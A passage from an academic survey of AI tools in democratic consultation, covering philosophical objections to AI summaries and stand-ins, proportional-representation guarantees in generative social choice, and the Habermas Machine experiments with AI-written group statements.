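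Opacity is still a problem when an AI's output only informs decisions. Revel and Pénigaud propose an AI Reflector, which would help people think through their opinions. It would then write a synthesis of where they agree and disagree. They acknowledge that the tool would not be interpretable. An official could not confirm that it had given every comment equal attention, and so would have good reason to read the comments before relying on the synthesis.

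Revel and Pénigaud also argue that citizens need to know what to expect from whoever governs them and need some way to hold them responsible. A language model, like a stand-in, provides neither. Revel and Pénigaud concede that people invent justifications too, but an official who does so can still face consequences. This is a good reason not to let a model make the decision, but a weaker objection to a minister who reads a model's summary, makes the decision, and answers for it.

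Revel and Pénigaud's warning about political opponents rests mainly on indeterminacy. If a government could claim that an output perfectly expressed what the people want, it could treat anyone who objected as opposing their own will. They therefore think it healthy for a gap to remain between the people and every account of them. An opponent of the car charge can point out that another reasonable way of counting would have favored a lower charge, and the minister has to reply with an argument about traffic or fairness.

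### Formal decisions and public debate

Lazar and Manuali reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing between settings where people use language models. They would keep the models out of formal democratic decision-making, partly because they think some democratic activities matter in themselves, so a society loses something by automating them even if the decisions are no worse. They also worry that models could displace the fair and transparent procedures that people need when their interests and values conflict.

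They are more hopeful about the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups around public issues, and hold leaders to account. A tenants' union could use a model to search all 5,000 comments on the car charge, find others with the same complaint, and challenge the minister's account of the comments. The union would gain no power to decide anything, and a rival group could use a different model to argue back.

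Revel and Pénigaud take a similar division from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. People discover problems and develop opinions in places such as cafés, unions and newspapers, while parliaments, agencies and courts turn those opinions into binding decisions and must justify them. AI outputs belong in the first category, as contributions to opinion rather than binding decisions.

A government consultation doesn't fall clearly on either side of this line, because the ministry runs it to make a decision but the comments carry no fixed weight. It is more useful to ask what officials do with the output. The output informs a decision if the decision-maker weighs it against other evidence and has to give reasons that could stand without it. It binds if it settles the matter, either because a rule makes it decisive or because officials treat it as conclusive.

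Under this definition, a summary can become binding without anyone intending it. Suppose the law leaves the minister free to decide, but the minister reads only the six-sentence summary and always does what most respondents prefer. The summary then has almost as much power as a referendum, without the safeguards. The minister's stated reasons can help to expose this. A minister who says "The charge will cut traffic, and most of those who wrote in accept it" gives residents something to argue about, while one who says "The charge is what the public wants" uses the summary as the whole justification.

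### Lafont's objection to blind deference

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) develops a related objection to human assemblies called mini-publics, in which randomly chosen citizens receive balanced information about an issue and deliberate on it. Some theorists want a mini-public's conclusions to take effect without approval from voters or elected officials, because its members resemble the public and have thought harder about the issue than most people.

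Lafont replies that these advantages undermine each other. The members resemble the public when they arrive, but deliberation often changes their minds, as organizers intend. Afterwards their views may differ from those of people who did not take part, and she considers it "usurpation" to present those views as the voice of the people. Software that prompts participants to reconsider their opinions before it writes a group statement has the same problem. The more it helps people reflect, the less safely anyone can assume that the statement matches what other residents think.

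In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) says that people defer blindly when they have no reason to expect that someone else's decision will match the one they would make after thinking about the issue with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers blindly, but one who knows little about pensions and follows a party that shares her values does not. Lafont's objection to blind deference is therefore compatible with the mental shortcuts that busy people need.

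Random selection does not solve the problem, because if an assembly splits 60 to 40, a resident who took no part has no particular reason to think she would have joined the majority. Lafont argues that agreeing to accept the result doesn't solve it either, since people who freely hand all decisions to a dictator are not governing themselves, even if they can take the power back later.

She also describes how blind deference can distort the evidence of public support. Suppose 65 percent of voters would back a proposal on their own judgment, but people with no opinion follow an assembly's recommendation and raise the figure to 80 percent. The opponents then appear to be a much smaller minority than they are among people who have considered the proposal. A widely quoted AI summary could have the same effect if undecided residents used it as a guide to answering the next survey.

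Goodin (2020), in *Between Full Endorsement and Blind Deference*, replies that people have many reasonable ways to take account of others' judgments without surrendering their own. He also thinks it impossible for everyone to endorse every law, if endorsement means anything like complete consensus. Lafont answers that she rejects only blind deference, and can do so without demanding full agreement. This narrows the dispute, since both would presumably let a resident read an AI summary, notice an argument she had missed, and change her mind. Lafont objects when institutions expect the resident to accept the conclusion because it came from the summary.

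Her definition has a surprising consequence for AI stand-ins, which she does not discuss. If Ana had good evidence that her stand-in predicted her considered opinions accurately, deferring to it would not be politically blind in Lafont's sense, whereas deferring to a summary of 5,000 strangers might be. The case against letting the stand-in vote would then have to rely on the fact that Ana neither authorized nor controls it. More fundamentally, Lafont holds that people who impose a law on others owe them a justification that engages with their actual views, even when those views seem mistaken. That requirement would still apply, because predicting that Ana would accept a justification does not give her one.

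Lafont sees good uses for mini-publics that have no power to decide. If informed deliberation leads most members of an assembly to adopt a minority's position, the minority can use that result to challenge public opinion and demand that people reconsider the issue. Similarly, people can use a summary to start an argument without anyone having to accept it as final. Opponents of the car charge could point to the passage about night buses and ask the minister for an answer.

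### Whether anyone has listened

Most of these arguments concern how officials reach decisions, but the political theorist Lowry Pressly examines how AI affects the experience of being a citizen. Pressly's *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* considers what people may lose and gain when sophisticated machines become their partners in democratic deliberation. Pressly notes that theorists have paid less attention to this experience and to civic education than to AI's effects on policymaking and representation.

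The phone menu suggests a distinction that also applies to summaries, although Pressly writes about conversation with machines and someone who submits a comment to a ministry may not converse with anything. A night-shift worker may want the ministry to know that there is no bus at four in the morning, and an accurate summary can tell it that. She may also want someone with power over her to understand her situation and respond. At a public hearing, an official can ask her which route she takes, and she can tell whether the official has understood her answer. A summary gives her no such exchange, however accurately it reports her comment. Whether people miss that exchange may depend on what they hoped for, since someone reporting a broken streetlight might care only that it gets fixed.

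Defenders of AI summaries can accept much of this and still object that it compares the technology with an ideal consultation. Reading all 5,000 comments at five minutes each would take an official about 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. Busy officials may instead sample the comments, skim them, or rely on a colleague's notes, and most of the people who wrote in will never get a response. A resident whose comment would otherwise go unread has little reason to prefer that to an AI summary. Lazar and Manuali concede that officials' reading plausibly loses information and carries bias, which supports this reply.

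The reply is right that a human analyst who writes "the group's view" has to choose a rule for combining opinions, just as the designer of a model's instructions does, so the example of the seven voters is no reason to prefer one over the other. A careful civil servant who sorts comments into themes by hand can also run into the discursive dilemma. If a model's summary includes the problem with night buses and a hurried official would have missed it, the minister is better informed with the model. Whether models do this reliably needs to be tested.

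However, existing summaries deserve little weight because of their weaknesses. An AI summary of the same quality would deserve the same modest weight, so the comparison supports using it to inform the minister but not to bind anyone. The comparison also assumes that AI summaries would not change how officials work. An official who has skimmed 300 comments knows that 4,700 remain and may go back for more, but a fluent summary of all 5,000 can look complete enough that nobody opens the originals. Officials reading different samples may also notice different things, while one model with one set of instructions could repeat the same omission in every consultation a government runs.

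People may have a claim to a response even though officials already ignore most submissions. If Lafont is right, the ministry owes opponents of the charge an answer to their objections, however it learned of them. Software that saves ten weeks of reading makes it easier to give that answer. In one of those weeks, a member of staff could spend twelve minutes replying to each of the 200 night-shift workers.

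## Mathematical guarantees of proportional representation

A ministry that publishes several statements instead of a single public view can choose them with rules that social choice researchers have adapted from committee elections, with statements in place of candidates. Some of these rules have mathematically proven guarantees. In *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), Revel and Pénigaud describe generative social choice as the only method so far with verifiable theoretical guarantees of representation. These guarantees are narrower than the word "representation" suggests, and they depend on a language model predicting people's opinions correctly.

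### Justified representation

Suppose *n* people approve or reject each statement in a set, and a list has room for *k* of the statements. A group of *n*/*k* people is large enough to deserve one place on the list. Justified representation, a condition that Haris Aziz and colleagues published in 2017, requires that whenever all members of a group at least this large approve the same statement, at least one of them approves something on the list.

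*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a platform that has six users and highlights three comments. The platform picks the comments with the most support across two political sides, but only two of the six users approve any of them. Justified representation rules out this choice because the quota is two users (six users divided by three comments), and the two remaining users on each side agree on a comment that the platform left out.

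Requiring only one satisfied member per group is stronger than it seems, because the condition also applies to every smaller group that still meets the quota. With 100 people and a list of five statements, the quota is 20, so among the people who approve any given statement, at most 19 can find nothing they approve on the list.

The bigger problem is that a few popular statements can satisfy the condition and leave the rest of the list unconstrained. Suppose the 100 people belong to camps of 60, 25 and 15, and each person approves only statements from their own camp. One statement from the camp of 60 and one from the camp of 25 are enough to satisfy the condition. The other three of the five statements could all come from the camp of 15, giving 15 percent of the people 60 percent of the list. Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for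 Online Deliberation* that when Revel and colleagues selected eight comments from a set of real opinions, one or two were typically enough to satisfy the condition, leaving about 75 percent of the list without a guarantee.

### Balanced justified representation

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, close this gap by making each statement represent an equal share of the people. They also use ratings instead of simple approval. A list of *k* statements satisfies balanced justified representation if it is possible to assign each of the *n* people to one statement on the list so that:

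1. Each statement has *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down.
2. No group of at least *n*/*k* people has a claim to a different statement. A group has a claim if there is some rating level that the different statement reaches for every member, while every member's assigned statement falls below it.

For the three camps, this works out as follows:

| Camp | Size divided by the quota of 20 | Guaranteed statements |
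|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 3 | 3 |
| 25 people | 1.25 | 1 |
| 15 people | 0.75 | 0 |

The camp of 60 is entitled to three statements, because two would represent only 40 of its members and the remaining 20 would all prefer another one. The camp of 25 is entitled to one statement, since the five members left over are too few for a second. The camp of 15 falls short of the quota of 20. It may still get the fifth place, but if no statement appeals to both its members and the five left over from the camp of 25, the rule allows any statement to fill that place.

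Whoever sets the length of the list therefore decides which minorities are entitled to a statement. With seven statements instead of five, the quota falls to about 14.3, and the camp of 15 is entitled to one. In the car charge consultation, the 200 night-shift workers were 4 percent of the 5,000 respondents, so they would be entitled to a statement about buses only if the list had at least 25 entries.

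Without the common rating level, the second condition would sometimes be impossible to satisfy. It would rule out any list that leaves a large enough group whose members would all prefer the same other statement. Fish and colleagues give an example with six people in two separate trios and a list of three statements, so one trio gets at most one statement that its members value. Preferences within each trio run in a circle, as in Condorcet's paradox, so whichever statement that trio gets, two of its members would both prefer the same alternative, and two people are enough to meet the quota. Under the actual definition they have no claim, because one would move from a rating of 1 to 2 and the other from 0 to 1, and no single level is above both old ratings but no higher than either new one.

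### Why a single statement protects no minority

If the list has only one statement, the quota is *n*/1, so only a group that includes everyone is entitled to representation. In a population of 100, a statement meets the guarantee as long as one person gives it the top rating, however much the other 99 dislike it. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect minorities or even majorities. This matters for systems such as the Habermas Machine, which produce one group statement.

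*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different guarantee, the proportional veto core, which gives each group power to block statements in proportion to its size. In a population of 100, a group of 15 can block a statement if more than 85 percent of what the model would write consists of alternatives that all 15 prefer.

The proportional veto core contrasts with the Schulze method, a voting rule that favors majorities. Suppose 100 people vote on 100 statements written by a model. One statement insults a minority, and the other 99 are neutral and seem interchangeable to voters. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins under the Schulze method. Under the proportional veto core, any two voters could block it if they both preferred all the neutral statements.

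A veto lets a minority keep out what it dislikes most, but doesn't put the minority's own view into the text. The veto is also weaker if the model rarely writes anything the minority likes, because the minority will struggle to find enough alternatives to block a statement. Chooi and colleagues therefore say that the range of statements must be broadly acceptable to voters. Their experiments used opinions that ChatGPT generated for invented people. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) describes another way to produce a single statement, which applies a fairness rule each time the model chooses the next token.

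### How generative social choice builds a list

Generative social choice uses a language model for two tasks. One is to predict how a particular person would rate a particular statement. The other is to write the statement that a given number of people, out of a larger set, would all rate as highly as possible. For 100 people and five statements, the procedure is:

1. Find the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is as high as possible.
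2. Add it to the list and assign it to the 20 people predicted to rate it highest.
3. Set those 20 aside and repeat with the remaining 80, then 60, 40 and 20.

A proof by contradiction shows that the list satisfies balanced justified representation. Suppose 20 people all rate some missing statement at 5 or more but rate their assigned statements below 5. All 20 were still present at the start of the first round that set any of them aside, so the missing statement was available and had at least 20 ratings of 5 or more. The procedure picks the statement whose 20th-highest rating is greatest, so its choice also had at least 20 such ratings. Everyone set aside in that round therefore rated their assigned statement at 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

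In the example with three camps, the first four rounds produce three statements for the camp of 60 and one for the camp of 25. The final round must produce one statement for the remaining 20 people, five from the camp of 25 and the whole camp of 15. The goal is a statement whose lowest rating among them would be as high as possible, which may be a vague compromise.

A revised version of the paper reports an August 2024 pilot on abortion policy. One hundred US residents wrote about their views and rated how well five example statements captured their viewpoint, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). Fish and colleagues hid one rating at a time and asked GPT-4o to predict it from everything else the person had supplied. The predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two actual ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7 percent of the time. This is good accuracy,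 but the model had far more information about each person than a typical consultation comment provides, including their ratings of the four other statements.

Because GPT-4o was worse at finding people who could agree, Fish and colleagues used clustering software to group similar participants. They then had the model draft a statement for each group and kept the draft with the best predicted ratings.

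The resulting list had three clearly pro-choice statements, one clearly pro-life statement, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that produced the highest average rating. Eighty-four people rated their assigned statement 5 or 6. But GPT-4o also did well without the procedure. When it simply read all the original responses and wrote five statements, 78 people rated their assigned statement 5 or 6.

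Fish and colleagues could not establish whether their list satisfied balanced justified representation, because that would mean comparing it with every possible statement. Instead, they compared their list and a simpler one, checking each against the statements on the other. The largest group with a grievance against their list had five members, who all gave the top rating to a missing statement that abortion should be criminalized in all cases. The largest group with a grievance against the simpler list had nine. Both groups fall well short of the quota of 20, so this is weak evidence that the added complexity was necessary. The guarantee also allows a group of only five people with a distinctive view to go without their preferred statement.

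Large consultations are also difficult because a model can read only so much text at once. With 5,000 people and five statements, the quota is 1,000. Fish and colleagues prove that if the model can consider at most 800 people at a time when it writes, no procedure can guarantee a representative list in every possible case, however often it consults the model. They regard the cases that prevent a guarantee as contrived. They also prove that if opinions have some structure, such as varying along a few dimensions, random samples are enough and the sample size need not grow with the population. The samples may still be very large. For five statements, three dimensions of opinion and a one-in-a-million risk of failure, their formula gives about 12,000 people multiplied by an unspecified constant.

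### What happens when the model is wrong

The original proof assumes that the model never makes a mistake. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out what can still be guaranteed when it does. Suppose no prediction is off by more than one point and the model otherwise writes the best possible statements. The revised procedure then guarantees only that no group of 20 would all rate a missing statement 5 or higher while rating their assigned statements below 3. Someone who rates their assigned statement 3 or 4 no longer counts as badly served. The paper proves that no other procedure could do better with predictions of that quality. The average error of 0.93 in the abortion pilot does not meet the one-point assumption, because the limit has to hold for every prediction.

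The quota rises when the model writes weaker statements. If its statements attract only 70 percent of the support that the best ones would, a group needs about 29 members instead of 20 to be guaranteed a place, so the camp of 25 is no longer guaranteed one.

Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so that a group's share of the people determines its share of the words. They imagine nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. A list with two statements of equal length, one for each opinion, would satisfy the unbalanced form of the condition, but a reader might think the ten people were evenly split. The balanced form gives nine-tenths of the words to the nine people.

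PROSE's developers tested the software on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They sampled alternative statements and measured the share that a large enough group was entitled to have included. The share ranged from 5 to 19 percent for PROSE's lists and from 13 to 65 percent for lists that GPT-4o wrote in one step from the same texts. PROSE did better by this measure, but its lists still broke the condition that a perfect model would guarantee.

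GPT-4o, not reviewers or residents, rated all of these lists. It used a different and more expensive method from the one inside PROSE, so that PROSE would not be evaluated using its own predictions. The two methods' predictions agreed only weakly, which makes the test more independent. But both methods were supposed to estimate the same opinions, so at least one must have done so poorly.

### Auditing questions for an expert panel

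Ariel Procaccia, a co-author of both papers on generative social choice, has also worked on checking existing lists. In a deliberative poll, a kind of mini-public, small groups of participants propose questions for experts. The experts have time for only a few, which a moderator usually picks. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the chosen questions represented those participants had proposed, using 12 panels from polls on US democratic reform and AI.

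Their audit looks for the largest group with a claim to a participant's question that the list omits, and divides that group's size by the quota. A score below 1 means the list satisfies justified representation. The audit detects only neglected groups, unlike a coverage score, which measures how closely a summary matches one participant's contribution.

| How the questions were chosen | Range of scores across 12 panels | Panels with a score below 1 |
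|---|---|---|
| At random from participants' questions (average) | 1.08–1.46 | 0 |
| By the moderator | 0.74–2.23 | 6 |
| Written by GPT-4o (average of 100 lists) | 0.55–1.05 | 9 |
| Best of GPT-4o's 100 lists | 0.28–0.58 | 12 |
| Best selection of participants' own questions | 0.24–0.53 | 12 |

The moderators failed the test in half the panels. In the worst case, a 2023 panel with 293 participants, the neglected group was more than twice the size of the quota. GPT-4o usually did better, but a ministry that publishes a single list from a model can't assume it will pass. The lists in the bottom two rows were certain to do well because researchers chose them for their low scores. Moderators may have had other aims, such as asking questions the experts could answer.

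Participants' own questions did at least as well as the model's best questions in nine of the 12 panels, and they have the advantage that participants actually asked them. The main reasons for rewriting them are therefore speed and polish.

All these scores depend on guesses about what participants wanted. The researchers had no ratings, so they assumed that participants would value a question more if it resembled their own. To measure resemblance, software turned each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compared the embeddings. De and colleagues tested this method on pairs of questions from Quora and found it good at recognizing duplicates, but they acknowledge that nobody asked the participants whether they were satisfied.

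Procaccia later helped test that kind of assumption and found weak support for it. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, used data from 1,462 people who had written opinions and rated other statements. Given a person's own text and two statements that the person had rated differently, four standard embedding models picked the preferred one only 58 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then wrote pairs in which one statement kept the person's wording but reversed the opinion, while the other kept the opinion but changed the wording. Accuracy fell to between 6 and 48 percent. Such models can place "It should be illegal" closer to "It should be legal" than to a paraphrase.

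This doesn't invalidate the audit, because questions differ from opinions. Someone who asks what a reform would cost may be content if the panel hears a similar question from an opponent. But the same method would work poorly for checking a list of opinions about the car charge, where supporters and opponents use many of the same words. Blair and colleagues improved the predictions by training the software on pairs like theirs, and found that a simpler adjustment worked very well where participants had already voted on the topic.

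### Comparing rules for selecting opinions

Platforms also use rules that don't guarantee representation. Hafid and colleagues compared several of them on opinions that US participants wrote and voted on through Remesh, mostly about the right to protest. One rule picked the opinions with the most approvals. Another, called bridging, picked those with the most support across political groups. A third selected for variety, and others approximated justified representation and its balanced form. The researchers added their own rule, which combines balance with a preference against near-duplicates.

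No rule performed best on every measure. On divisive questions, when the list had two or three opinions, the new rule usually left the fewest people without one they approved of. On somewhat longer lists, the rule that selects for variety sometimes beat both forms of justified representation. Picking the most popular opinions did about as well as choosing at random, or worse, because it tended to select several versions of the same view. Bridging selected the most widely acceptable opinions, but it requires information about people's politics.

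None of the study's five measures tracked whether larger camps got more places on the list, which is the main thing balance adds. The study is therefore better evidence that these rules reach more people than that they divide the list fairly. It also used approximations of the balanced rules, because checking the condition exactly would take too long in a large consultation.

Some related guarantees are easier to check. Software that sorts comments into clusters can pick a central comment to represent each one. *Check, Please* (He, Vollen and Elkind, 2026) studies how an outsider could tell whether those choices represent large groups fairly. It proves that one established test cannot be verified efficiently unless P equals NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It also proposes a test that looks only at the tightest groups around each comment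 left out. This test is fast enough for large datasets, and a selection that passes it also meets a broader fairness standard if the permitted distances are tripled. An independent body could run this test without trusting the software that made the selection, but would still need distances that reflect what people agree with.

### What the guarantees assume

The most important assumption is that the model predicts ratings correctly. If it errs in the same way for everyone, the order of its predictions may stay the same and the list may be unaffected. The problem is much worse if the model predicts one group's ratings badly, for example because its members write in an unfamiliar style. The procedure could then assign them to a statement they dislike and record them as satisfied. A good average score would not reveal this if the group was small. Fish and colleagues say that researchers must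 study and counteract such biases before anyone uses the method for important decisions, and must protect it against participants who hide instructions to the model in their answers.

The guarantees also cover only the people whose opinions are used as input. A proportional list of ten statements from the car charge consultation would give supporters seven, although they are a minority in the city. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) extends proportional representation to viewpoints from simulated people, so a list could represent the simulations perfectly without representing any real group.

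For high-stakes decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend letting participants vote on each other's statements as well as on the finished list. Organizers would adopt the list only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group with a claim. This would replace predictions with real votes, but 5,000 people rating 5,000 statements each would have to cast 25 million votes. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that on platforms such as Polis and Remesh, each participant evaluates only a small fraction of the statements. Organizers could instead ask everyone to rate the list and the same small random sample of participants' statements. If a large enough group had a claim to one of those statements, the list would fail regardless of the model's predictions.

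## Controlled experiments with AI-written group statements

The proofs behind generative social choice show what a list of statements would achieve if a model predicted people's ratings correctly, but not whether people who disagree will accept a text that a model writes for them. Google DeepMind tested this with the Habermas Machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

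The 2023 experiments used versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the part that predicts people's preferences as "relatively small and dated". The results are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do. However, Chinchilla, which had been trained on people's rankings of statements, predicted preferences better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer and much larger model without that training.

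### How the machine drafts a statement

Groups of about five people considered three questions in an hour, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to each other. For each question, the procedure was:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion in private, in 65 words on average.
2. The machine produced several group statements. Participants rated how much they agreed with each one and ranked them.
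3. Participants read the top-ranked statement and wrote private critiques of it.
4. The machine used the critiques to produce revised statements, and participants rated and ranked those too.
5. Each participant chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

The machine used a simulated election to choose the statements that participants saw. One model wrote 16 candidate statements, a second model used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. According to Chooi and colleagues, the machine ran this process four times to produce the four statements that participants ranked. Participants therefore ranked only four of the 64 drafts, and the other 60 were eliminated based on predicted rankings.

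The machine's predecessor, which Bakker and colleagues described in 2022, combined predicted levels of agreement instead of rankings. They tried several ways of doing this, from treating everyone's agreement equally to considering only the person who agreed least. The choice of method can decide the result. Suppose a model predicts how strongly five people would agree with three drafts, from 1 to 7:

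| Draft | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eve | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.6 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.4 | 1 |

Draft A has the highest average, and draft B is best for the person who agrees least. The Habermas Machine would pick draft C. It uses the Schulze method, which depends only on how each person ranks the drafts, and three of the five people prefer C to each of the others.

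In 2026, Tessler and colleagues warned that combining levels of agreement treats one person's 7 as equal to another's and may reward people who exaggerate. Rankings avoid both problems, but they don't show how much Ana and Ben dislike draft C. Under the proportional veto core, Ana and Ben could block draft C because they make up 40 percent of the group and prefer two-thirds of the drafts to it.

### The comparison with human mediators

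To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups and randomly chose one member of each group to mediate. These mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and a bonus for each statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time.

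The AI modestly outperformed amateurs in a small part of the study. Only 439 people took part in this comparison, although the paper's abstract mentions all 5,734 participants in the sentence reporting that people preferred the AI's statements. The comparison tested only first drafts, because neither side's statements went through a critique phase.

The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, and longer statements tended to do better. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate set of 155 raters found them clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The raters saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The paper's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among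 the machine's advantages. This may refer to another finding, that the machine's statements seemed less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the revised statements. Participants ranked the revisions that used their critiques above those that didn't.

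### How opinions moved

Participants also reported their positions before and after the session. The researchers measured agreement within a group as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 (80 minus 20). Scores rose by about eight points on average. In one set of experiments, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 23 to 39 percent.

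The researchers also tested whether reading other people's opinions would have the same effect on its own. They had 372 people rate each other's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not rise, which is good evidence that the procedure did more than expose people to other views. But these participants did not write critiques either, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the statement.

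The procedure, rather than the AI, may be what makes people's views converge. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. If this result holds up, a person who collects private opinions and writes a statement the group likes can bring people's views closer together about as well as the AI can.

Participants reported no change of view in 60 percent of rounds and movement toward the group's opinion in 30 percent. When views shifted, they tended to shift toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. The final survey came right after the discussion, so it did not measure whether the changes lasted.

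### The weight given to dissenters

Tessler and colleagues identified the minority in each group by whether members' initial ratings were above or below neutral. To estimate how much the minority influenced a group statement, they turned every opinion and statement into an embedding. They drew a line between the embeddings of a plain "yes" and a plain "no" to the question and measured where each text fell along it. They then calculated which mixture of the members' positions best matched the group statement's position.

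For example, if the minority's opinions fall at 0 on the line and the majority's at 100, a statement at 71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The first statements averaged this weight, and minorities made up an average of 29 percent of their groups, so their influence matched their size. In the revised statements, the weight rose to 0.36, which would move the example statement from 71 to 64. The weight probably rose because the first statement favored the majority, the minority objected, and the machine took the objections into account.

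This method measures which way a statement leans, but not whether it includes the minority's reasons. A statement about the car charge could move toward the opponents by sounding less enthusiastic and still leave out the night buses. The measure is also rough, since the positions of people's written opinions accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how they rated their own stance. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe found that standard embeddings can confuse similar wording with similar opinions, which is another reason for caution.

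Chooi and colleagues point out that the result holds only on average. The average would look fair even if one group's minority got far less than its share while another's got more.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants came from an online platform for paid research. The researchers also worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that runs citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. This group met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Unlike a normal citizens' assembly, this one had no expert testimony or fact-finding.

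Participants again tended to agree with the group statements and moved closer together. Because every group discussed the same nine questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found some evidence of this on five questions:

| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
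| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strongest for the first two. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers also checked whether groups moved toward a position because the machine's statements leaned that way. They found no significant link, which is evidence against a large effect but does not rule out a small one.

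The asylum question illustrates Lafont's objection to treating a mini-public as the voice of the people. A minister could truthfully announce that most members of a representative assembly supported easier entry, even though most did not support it when they arrived. The result is better read as evidence of what people might think after discussing the issue, but these participants had heard from no experts.

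Later accounts have made the study sound stronger than it was. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but only the 200 people in the assembly were. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements, but the figure is the percentage of choices that favored those statements. Small errors like these can give a group statement more authority than the experiment supports.

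### Newer experiments with AI facilitators

Several later experiments had a language model facilitate a live group conversation instead of writing a statement for approval. They tested whether AI can help groups in other ways, but didn't repeat the comparison behind the 56 percent figure.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) studied groups whose members each held different information. Groups with an AI facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator and about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Human facilitators made no significant difference compared with no facilitator. A single message at the start was less effective than the AI facilitator, so the benefit probably came from continued prompting.

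Sharing more information does not guarantee a better decision. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups chose between candidates, one of whom was the correct choice. Information about that candidate spread most when a model facilitated the whole group. It spread less when facilitation was aimed at individual members, but those groups were better at using what they knew to vote correctly. Both studies also used tasks that are easier to score than political questions. Researchers can count shared facts or check a vote against the right answer, but they have no such answer to check against when a group decides whether a city should charge drivers.

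### Approval without argument

Philosophers and political theorists have mainly criticized what counts as success for the Habermas Machine. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation* (Communications of the ACM), argues that people who interact only with a machine are not deliberating. On this view, high ratings show that the machine has found wording people find agreeable, which it can do without addressing the underlying conflict. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, adds that the machine combines people's preferences as they are, whereas deliberation should help people work out what their preferences ought to be.

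Tessler and colleagues can reply that many participants did reconsider their views, and that the critiques let participants challenge the text. They also suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think it reports a disagreement fairly, even if they don't share every view in it. That is a reasonable defense of a good statement, but ratings alone are not enough to tell a good statement from a vague one. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues conceded that aiming for endorsement in much larger groups might produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance".

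In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much support each policy would get from 90 people an AI had interviewed earlier. Some students could listen to recordings of the interviewees explaining their experiences and reasons. The others saw only the distribution of predicted support.

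Both sets of students ended up with about 70 to 75 percent predicted support, but those who heard the recordings wrote statements that acknowledged other perspectives more often, scoring 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for the others. The support figures alone would not have shown this difference. The students who heard the recordings also reported understanding other people better. One student without the recordings described adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". The study was small, and the interviewees never voted on the policies.

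*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* concludes from such criticisms that participants should be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions. The Habermas Machine's critique phase partly allows this, but participants see only the finished statements and cannot check the predictions used to eliminate most of the drafts. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people these predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

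### People who never meet

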